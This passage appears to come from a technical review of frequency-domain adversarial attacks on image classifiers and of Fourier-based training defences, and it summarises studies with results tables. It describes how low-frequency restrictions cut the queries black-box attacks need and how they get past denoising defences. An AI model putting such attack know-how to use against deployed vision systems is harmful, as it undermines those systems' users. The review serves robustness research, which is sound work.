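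But the perturbations' energy rises as the band narrows, except for a slight drop in the last row, probably because the average covers only the images that the attack fooled. Guo and colleagues call the perturbations at r = 1/8 near-optimal, although they are 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted ones. Restricting the attack to low frequencies can never make the smallest successful perturbation smaller, because an unrestricted attack can use low frequencies too.

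The increase is still much smaller than it would be for a linear classifier with equal weights at all frequencies, where an attack at r = 1/8 would need 64 times the energy, not 2.5 times. If the network were linear near each image, the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients would hold about 40% of its gradient's energy, which is far more than an equal share but less than the other coefficients would hold together.

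### Fewer queries

A second test by Guo and colleagues did hold energy fixed. They added random noise of a given ℓ2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. Noise confined to r = 1/8 changed the prediction most often, and noise spread over all frequencies did so least often.

Many black-box attacks try random directions. Guo and colleagues restricted the random noise to low frequencies in two of them, the boundary attack and an attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES). The boundary attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and repeatedly takes a random step, followed by a small step towards the original image, keeping the result if the network still misclassifies it. The NES attack also uses the loss. It estimates the gradient by adding random noise many times and weighting each noise pattern by the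 resulting loss.

Two later attacks adopted the same restriction to the 9,408-dimensional block. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) has access only to labels, while *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has access to the probabilities of all classes. Their results and those of Guo and colleagues are for ResNets on ImageNet. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change per pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

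| Attack | Measure | All frequencies | Low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, Guo and colleagues | Median queries to reach an MSE of 0.001 | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES, Guo and colleagues | Median queries to reach a chosen wrong label | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| Li and colleagues | Success at an MSE of 0.001 after 10,000 queries | 50% | 76% |
| Reza and colleagues | Median ℓ2 norm after 4,000 queries | 15.8 | 9.3 |

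These comparisons are fair in terms of energy. All but the NES test either fix the ℓ2 size of the perturbation or report it as the result. The NES attack limits the largest pixel change instead, but its average ℓ2 norm was almost the same with the low-frequency restriction (6.92) as without it (6.85).

The reduction in queries for the boundary attack is probably overstated, though. The ordinary version makes two queries per iteration and the low-frequency version only one, because Guo and colleagues also fixed the size of its random steps. Fixing the step size could account for up to half of the reduction. The NES result doesn't have this problem, but that attack used a wide band (r = ½), so "low" there means the lower half of the frequency range in each direction.

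Reza and colleagues varied only the width of the band. Their attack had to replace the network's two top-ranked labels with two chosen ones. After 4,000 queries, it succeeded on 72 of 100 images with r = 1/4 and on 47 without the restriction. After 8,000 queries, the gap shrank to 99 against 89. A narrower band, with r = 1/8, did slightly worse than r = 1/4 at both query counts.

Restricting the attack to low frequencies also helps against defences that remove fine detail. When Guo and colleagues compressed the inputs with JPEG or reduced them to 3-bit colour, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress, but the low-frequency version brought the average MSE down to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries.

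Attackers still use frequency information to reduce the number of queries they need. To attack models that reconstruct 3D scenes, *AdvSplat* (2026) divides images into blocks and perturbs only the lowest-frequency DCT coefficients of each block. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) derives its starting direction from the block-wise DCT of the unperturbed image, which requires no queries.

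### Why an easier search is not greater sensitivity

It is tempting to explain the savings by the smaller number of dimensions, but a theorem by Li and colleagues shows that this alone achieves nothing. Suppose an attacker estimates the gradient from B random directions, drawn from a subspace with n dimensions. The expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is then roughly

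c · ρ · √(B/n),

where ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace, and c is about 0.8 when n is large. A random subspace with 1/16 of the dimensions contains about a quarter of the gradient's length. The smaller n then raises the similarity by a factor of four, the smaller ρ lowers it by the same factor, and the attacker gains nothing.

The attacker gains only if the subspace holds more than its proportional share of the gradient. Li and colleagues report that well-chosen subspaces with 1/16 of the dimensions can reach ρ = ½. With 100 queries, this doubles the similarity from about 0.02 to 0.04, although they give 0.06, which is more than their formula allows. Since the similarity grows with the square root of the number of queries, B, doubling it would otherwise take four times as many queries.

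Li and colleagues found that two alternatives worked about as well as the DCT: enlarging small random images, and using the main directions of variation in other networks' gradients. After 10,000 queries, both had a success rate of 74%, compared with 76% for the DCT. The test used 50 pairs of images, so the difference is a single pair.

A linear classifier with 16 frequencies can have the same proportions. In this example, its weight is 2 at the lowest frequency and 0.89 at each of the other 15, so the lowest frequency has a quarter of the total energy. The table gives the change in score for perturbations of length 1.

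| Frequencies allowed | Typical random perturbation | Best perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest only | 2 | 2 |
| The other 15 | 0.89 | 3.5 |
| All 16 | 1 | 4 |

An attacker who has to guess does best at the lowest frequency, but one who knows the weights and must choose between the two bands does better in the higher band, because its 15 weak frequencies add up to more than the one strong frequency in the lower band. Query savings are therefore evidence that the network is more sensitive to low frequencies per coefficient, but not that the smallest successful perturbation lies there.

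In real networks, the energy may be less concentrated than in this example. One estimate is that 1/16 of the dimensions hold a quarter of the energy, whereas Guo and colleagues' white-box attack suggests that 1/64 of them hold 40%. The estimates come from different experiments, and the second assumes that the network is linear around each image.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared sensitivity across frequencies more directly by measuring margins in bands of equal size. The margins were smallest at low frequencies on ImageNet but nearly even across bands on CIFAR-10. The researchers use the features networks learn from the data to explain why low-frequency attacks need fewer queries. This suggests that the reduction in queries on ImageNet may not carry over to datasets with useful detail at high frequencies.

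### Transfer to defended networks

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether an attack benefits from low frequencies in particular or from any restriction on its frequencies. They compared four DCT masks, which kept equal numbers of low-frequency, middle-frequency, high-frequency or randomly chosen coefficients. Their attack was a version of PGD with momentum, in which each step also uses earlier gradients. They ran it on 1,000 images, limiting the change to each pixel to 16/255 for attacks that aimed at any wrong label and 32/255 for attacks that aimed at a chosen one.

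The targets were an undefended network (NASNet), an adversarially trained network, and the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each of the four processes the image, for example by removing noise or smoothing it, before passing it to an adversarially trained network.

The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks throughout. Compared with the unrestricted attack, the results depended on the target:

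- Perturbations made on other networks fooled the defended networks much more often when confined to low frequencies, as long as any wrong label counted as success. Neither version could transfer a chosen label to them.
- Between undefended networks, the restriction brought no gain in transfer. With white-box access to NASNet, it made the attack weaker.
- With white-box access to the adversarially trained network, the restriction helped when the attack had only one step or had to reach a chosen label. It did not help when the attack had ten steps and could aim for any wrong label.

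Low-frequency perturbations fooled defended networks about as often as undefended ones, while unrestricted perturbations were much less successful against the defended networks. Low-frequency perturbations therefore have an advantage because the defences' processing steps add almost no protection against them. The winning defence was no harder to fool with these perturbations than the same network without its denoiser.

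Sharma and colleagues fixed the maximum pixel change but not the energy, so perturbations under different masks could differ in ℓ2 norm and visibility. At 16/255, people can see the low-frequency perturbations, but the unrestricted ones are hard to notice. Maiya and colleagues, who used a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, describe low-frequency perturbations as imperceptible.

The masks' names are also misleading. In the main setting, the low mask keeps indices up to 128 out of 299 in each direction, or waves of up to 64 cycles, whereas Zhang and colleagues' work on universal perturbations counted everything above 30 cycles as high. By the formulas in Sharma and colleagues' appendix, the middle mask starts at index 191 and the high mask at index 270. The test shows that the lower part of the spectrum is more useful to an attacker than the upper third, which fits Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that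 ImageNet networks are fairly robust to the highest frequencies.

On CIFAR-10, restricting attacks to low frequencies only made them less effective. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 coefficients to 37.0% with 8 × 8 and 26.5% with 4 × 4. These rates probably include the 12.9% of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Even excluding those images, the 8 × 8 attack, which used 1/16 of the coefficients, succeeded more than half as often as the unrestricted attack.

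### Dataset and adversarial training

Sharma and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a rich frequency spectrum. Maiya and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation. They trained networks on shrunken ImageNet images and found gradients similar to those at full size, so the difference seems to come from the content of the images.

Maiya and colleagues also attacked ResNet-18 networks with PGD confined to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against naturally trained networks, while low-frequency attacks were more successful against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum but left the frequencies in about the same order of attack success. The attacks all had the same ℓ∞ limit, which doesn't hold their energy fixed either.

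Huang and colleagues filtered finished PGD perturbations to compare high- and low-frequency bands of equal width. For naturally trained networks, the high-frequency band did more damage on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency band did more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Filtering removes energy along with frequencies, so one band may do more damage simply because it contains more of the perturbation's energy.

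Adversarial training thus moves the weakness towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10, as the heat maps also suggest, but on ImageNet much of the weakness is at low frequencies even before adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found a similar but smaller contrast in vision transformers on ImageNet. Perturbations for a naturally trained ViT-B/16 had less high-frequency content than those for its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but relatively more middle-frequency content than those for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16.

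A successful low-frequency attack on an adversarially trained network is therefore poor evidence of a bias built into convolutional networks, because the adversarial training may have caused the weakness. The weakness can also be avoided. When Maiya and colleagues trained networks on adversarial perturbations confined to low frequencies, the networks resisted attacks in the same band on all three datasets.

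## Training on Fourier noise as a defence

If adding certain waves to images fools a network, an obvious remedy is to add such waves to the training images. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, because sampling a random wave requires no gradients. Researchers have tested it thoroughly against single waves and common corruptions, and it works well. The much more limited evidence on optimised perturbations is discouraging.

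### One wave per colour channel

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, propose a method called auxiliary Fourier-basis augmentation (AFA). It treats each training image as follows:

1. For each colour channel, draw a frequency f uniformly between 1 and the image width, and a direction uniformly between 0 and 180 degrees.
2. Build the wave with that frequency and direction, scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1.
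3. Draw a strength from an exponential distribution, multiply the wave by it, add the wave to the channel and clip the result to the valid range.
4. Run both the perturbed image and an ordinary copy through the network. Compute the classification loss of each against the true label and average the two.

The exponential distribution produces mostly weak waves, with about 5% of draws above three times the mean. Mean strengths of 10 to 15 gave the largest gains in robustness. On a 224-pixel photograph, a wave of strength 10 has an amplitude of about 16 grey levels. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet heat maps used waves of norm 15.7, so the training waves can be about as strong as the waves in those maps.

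High frequencies fill most of the Fourier grid, and drawing f uniformly keeps them from dominating the training waves. But if f counts cycles across the image, its range extends to twice the highest frequency that a row of pixels can represent, so many of the higher draws will alias to lower frequencies.

The network processes both copies of an image with the same convolutional weights but separate batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using the mean and variance of the images they have processed. If both copies went through the same batch-normalisation layers, the waves would distort these statistics for ordinary images. At test time the network uses only the batch-normalisation layers for ordinary images.

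The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18. ImageNet-C is the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 73.7% | 68.9% | 32.9% |
| Waves, shared layers | 92.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary and wave copies, separate layers | 94.7% | 88.2% | 68.2% | 35.9% |

Vaish and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the separate layers and the second loss term are important. But unlike the network in the second row, the network in the last row also trains on ordinary copies, so the table can't show how much the separate layers contribute.

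Training on waves raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 46.2%, and slightly raised its accuracy on unperturbed images. The method also helps transformers, so it does not just correct a weakness specific to convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10-C, a small vision transformer gained 10.7 percentage points and ResNet-18 gained 14.6.

Some of the test corruptions resemble the training noise. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 47.6% on a second set of corrupted ImageNet images, which includes single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves. These two corruptions were among those with the largest improvements.

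### Waves as one ingredient among many

Soklaski and colleagues instead add waves to AugMix. AugMix sends an image through three parallel chains of one to three random operations, averages the results with random weights and blends the average with the original image. Its nine usual operations include rotation, shearing and reducing the number of colour levels. The new version, AugSVF, has a tenth operation that adds a wave of random frequency, direction and phase to the image. An extra loss term penalises the network when its class probabilities differ between the original image and its altered copies.

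The training waves have a norm of at most 2, and blending weakens them further. On average, each chain gets a third of the weight in the mix, and the mix gets half the weight when it is blended with the original, so a wave enters the training image at about a sixth of its strength. If all ten operations are equally likely, slightly under half of the altered copies contain a wave.

Even this weak exposure had a large effect. The table gives the average error over all single waves, with the error under the worst wave in brackets.

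| Norm per channel | CIFAR-10, AugSVF | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, AugMix | CIFAR-100, AugSVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% (8%) | 55% (92%) | 39% (69%) | 27% (29%) |
| 2 | 9% (15%) | 74% (98%) | 58% (95%) | 31% (40%) |
| 3 | 13% (27%) | 83% (99%) | 70% (98%) | 36% (55%) |
| 4 | 19% (44%) | 88% (99%) | 78% (99%) | 43% (69%) |

On CIFAR-10 at norm 2, AugSVF cut the error under the worst wave to 15%, from 83% with AugMix alone. Since the worst wave is chosen from all frequencies, the weakness to single waves did not move to another part of the spectrum. The protection extends to waves twice as strong as any in training, but is weaker there. Soklaski and colleagues tested with a phase they had left out of training, but this is a mild test of generalisation because training included nearby phases.

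The effect on common corruptions is smaller. The average error on CIFAR-10-C was 27.0% with standard training, 18.1% with waves as the only operation, 10.9% with AugMix and 9.9% with AugSVF. Waves alone reduce the error, but AugMix's ordinary operations reduce it more, and adding waves to them lowers it by only one more point. The gains were largest for severe noise and digital effects, while results got worse for contrast changes and impulse noise.

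### Why matching the spectrum is not enough

Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that training on noise with the spectrum of fog reduced accuracy on images with the densest fog. The table shows that accuracy on CIFAR-10 images fell at every fog severity. One might expect the opposite if training on a wave protects against that wave.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
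| Training on fog-like noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can't learn to ignore low frequencies as easily as high ones because low frequencies carry so much of a natural image.

A linear model helps show what such training does. Suppose the model has weights w and a squared loss, and each training image gets a wave of norm v with a random phase. The wave pushes the score up as often as down, so on average it adds only the square of its effect to the loss:

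v² · Σₖ pₖ·|F(w)ₖ|²,

where pₖ is the probability of drawing frequency k. This is a penalty on the weights at the frequencies in the noise. Gaussian noise with the same average spectrum gives exactly the same penalty. For a linear model, then, the spectrum is all that matters, and fog-like noise simply reduces the weights at low frequencies.

Unlike zero-mean noise with random phases, real fog brightens the picture and lowers its contrast, so its effects don't average out. A network that has learned to rely less on low frequencies must use finer detail, which fog also weakens. This may explain the result, but Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

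Training on more varied image changes worked better. AutoAugment is a set of image transformations chosen by automated search for accuracy on unperturbed images. Yin and colleagues compared it with other training methods on CIFAR-10-C, after removing its brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C includes those corruptions. The mean corruption error is the ratio of a network's error on each corruption to the naturally trained network's error, averaged over all corruptions and multiplied by 100.

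| Training | Average accuracy | Mean corruption error | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 77% | 100 | 90% | 82% | 68% | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 98 | 72% | 57% | 92% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 81% | 108 | 73% | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| AutoAugment | 86% | 64 | 95% | 95% | 78% | 71% |

Training with Gaussian noise raises average accuracy by six points but hardly improves the mean corruption error, because the resulting network's error on contrast changes is 2.4 times that of a naturally trained network. AutoAugment has no such failure and does worse than natural training only on pixelation. But its heat map shows that it is less robust than natural training at some frequencies, and Yin and colleagues warn researchers to look for new blind spots of this kind.

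Training on a variety of corruptions does not always help much with an unseen one, though. Training on every corruption except the one being tested raised accuracy from 57% to 85% on glass blur, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog.

### Swapping frequencies between images

Another approach is to exchange parts of the spectrum between training images instead of adding waves. In *HybridAugment++*, Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023) blur one image to get its low frequencies, then add the high frequencies that the same blur removes from another image. The mixture keeps the label of the blurred image, so the added detail is misleading and the network should learn to rely on it less. The "++" version also keeps the phases of the blurred part but replaces its Fourier magnitudes with those of a third image.

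The blur is weak. It uses a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of half a pixel, which leaves 57% of the amplitude at the highest horizontal frequency. Even there, more than half of the signal still comes from the correctly labelled image, so the method weakens the link between fine detail and the label but does not remove it.

The basic swap reduced the corruption error on CIFAR-10, averaged over five convolutional architectures, from 28.3% to 18.3%, and the "++" swap reduced it to 14.5%. The best version reached 8.9%, but it also applies operations such as rotation and shearing, which help even when no frequencies are exchanged. On ImageNet, the best version reduced the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 67.3. A stronger blur reduced it to 65.8 but raised the error on unperturbed images from 23.7% to 25.5%.

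### Penalising the gradient's spectrum

A third approach changes the loss rather than the images. Krishnamachari and colleagues add to it λ times the share of the input gradient's power that lies outside a chosen frequency band. Their low, middle and high bands each cover a third of the radius of the largest circle, centred on frequency zero, that fits in the spectrum. Another version rewards a gradient that spreads evenly over all frequency rings. Each training step needs a second backward pass because the loss depends on the input gradient.

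The penalty gives strong control over which frequencies a network uses. On CIFAR-10 images with all frequencies beyond a radius of 5 cycles removed, a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty to favour low frequencies was 78.3% accurate, compared with 18.6% for a standard one. However, its accuracy on unfiltered images was 87.1%, down from 94.9%.

In a 25-class subset of ImageNet, the best choice of band depended on the corruption:

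| Penalty | Unperturbed | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Towards low, λ = 1 | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Even spread, λ = 0.5 | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Even spread, λ = 1 | 85.5% | 62.3% | 40.5% | 42.4% |

Spreading the gradient spectrum evenly improved the results in every column at λ = 0.5, but doubling λ removed the gain on fog and most of the gain on contrast. Krishnamachari and colleagues recommend the smallest λ that produces the desired gradient spectrum.

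The evidence that this kind of penalty shifts a network's vulnerability to other frequencies is clearer than the evidence that it removes the vulnerability. When the penalty pushed a network towards middle frequencies, PGD perturbations against it also concentrated there, because an attack that follows the gradient adapts automatically to the frequencies the network is sensitive to.

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, steered the gradient in both directions with a similar penalty. They combined it with one-step FGSM adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

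| FGSM training | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards high frequencies | 67.2% | 50.9% | 62.9% | 57.7% |
| No penalty | 63.0% | 44.1% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Pushed towards low frequencies | 56.6% | 42.0% | 76.6% | 71.6% |

Robustness to noise rises as robustness to fog and contrast changes falls, but the evidence for a direct trade-off between robustness at high and low frequencies is weaker than this steady pattern suggests. Results in the first two rows varied by several points between runs, and FGSM training without the penalty had collapsed as described earlier. The last row is almost identical to the results of ordinary PGD training, so it may mainly show the effect of successful adversarial training.

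### Accuracy under optimised attacks

Chan and colleagues also tested their penalty against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Without adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% with or without the penalty. With FGSM training, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.01% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% that PGD training achieved. The penalty prevented the collapse of one-step training, as alias-free pooling did, but did not protect against PGD on its own.

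One reason is that the penalty depends only on how the gradient divides its strength among frequencies. Making the gradient ten times as large leaves the penalty unchanged, but a small perturbation then raises the loss ten times as much. Krishnamachari and colleagues' penalty has the same limitation.

Yucel and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, but only after adding FGSM adversarial training. That training alone gave 43.2% accuracy under attack. Adding the basic swap between images lowered accuracy slightly, to 42.1%, while the best version of their method raised it to 46.0%. The improvement is small, and most of the robustness comes from the adversarial training.

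Their ImageNet test omitted adversarial training and limited each pixel change to 1/255. Accuracy was 51.0% with standard training and 56.4% with their method. The 51.0% is hard to believe, because Grabinski and colleagues found 0.07% for a naturally trained ResNet-50 under a gradient attack of the same size. Their attack was probably much weaker than an attack of that size can be, so the five-point gain is poor evidence of robustness.

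Huang and colleagues add a different frequency term to adversarial training. It penalises differences between the DFTs of the network's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.2% to 50.0%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 82.0% to 80.0%. But the output is a list of class scores in an arbitrary order, so its frequencies do not correspond to spatial frequencies in the image. The gain probably comes from keeping the two outputs similar.

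Vaish and colleagues describe their wave-perturbed images as adversarial. As evidence, they plot a standard ResNet-50's features for three images and show that the features scatter similarly under random waves and under PGD. These plots do not measure accuracy under attack. Soklaski and colleagues' "targeted attack" chooses the worst single wave for the whole test set, which is a much weaker search than PGD.

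For the linear classifier from the discussion of heat maps, a combination of all frequencies was about 23 times as effective as the best single wave. If training made this classifier withstand every individual wave up to norm 4, a combined perturbation of norm 0.18 could still fool it. A pixel limit of 8/255 allows a norm of about 1.0 on a 32 × 32 greyscale image, so a classifier can resist strong visible waves and still have no resistance to standard attacks.

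A white-box attacker gains little from knowing the defence, because these methods change only the trained weights, which PGD already uses. It remains uncertain how well the methods work against attackers who cannot compute gradients. Such attackers could add two or three waves at once, or use the Gabor and Perlin patterns described earlier. Soklaski and colleagues leave open whether their training protects against optimised universal perturbations. Testing this would be a natural next step, because those perturbations also have to work on many images.

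Some newer defences against frequency-based attacks don't rely on augmentation. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses generative models, and *TaFD* (2026) uses frequency decoupling to defend against a mixture of attack types.
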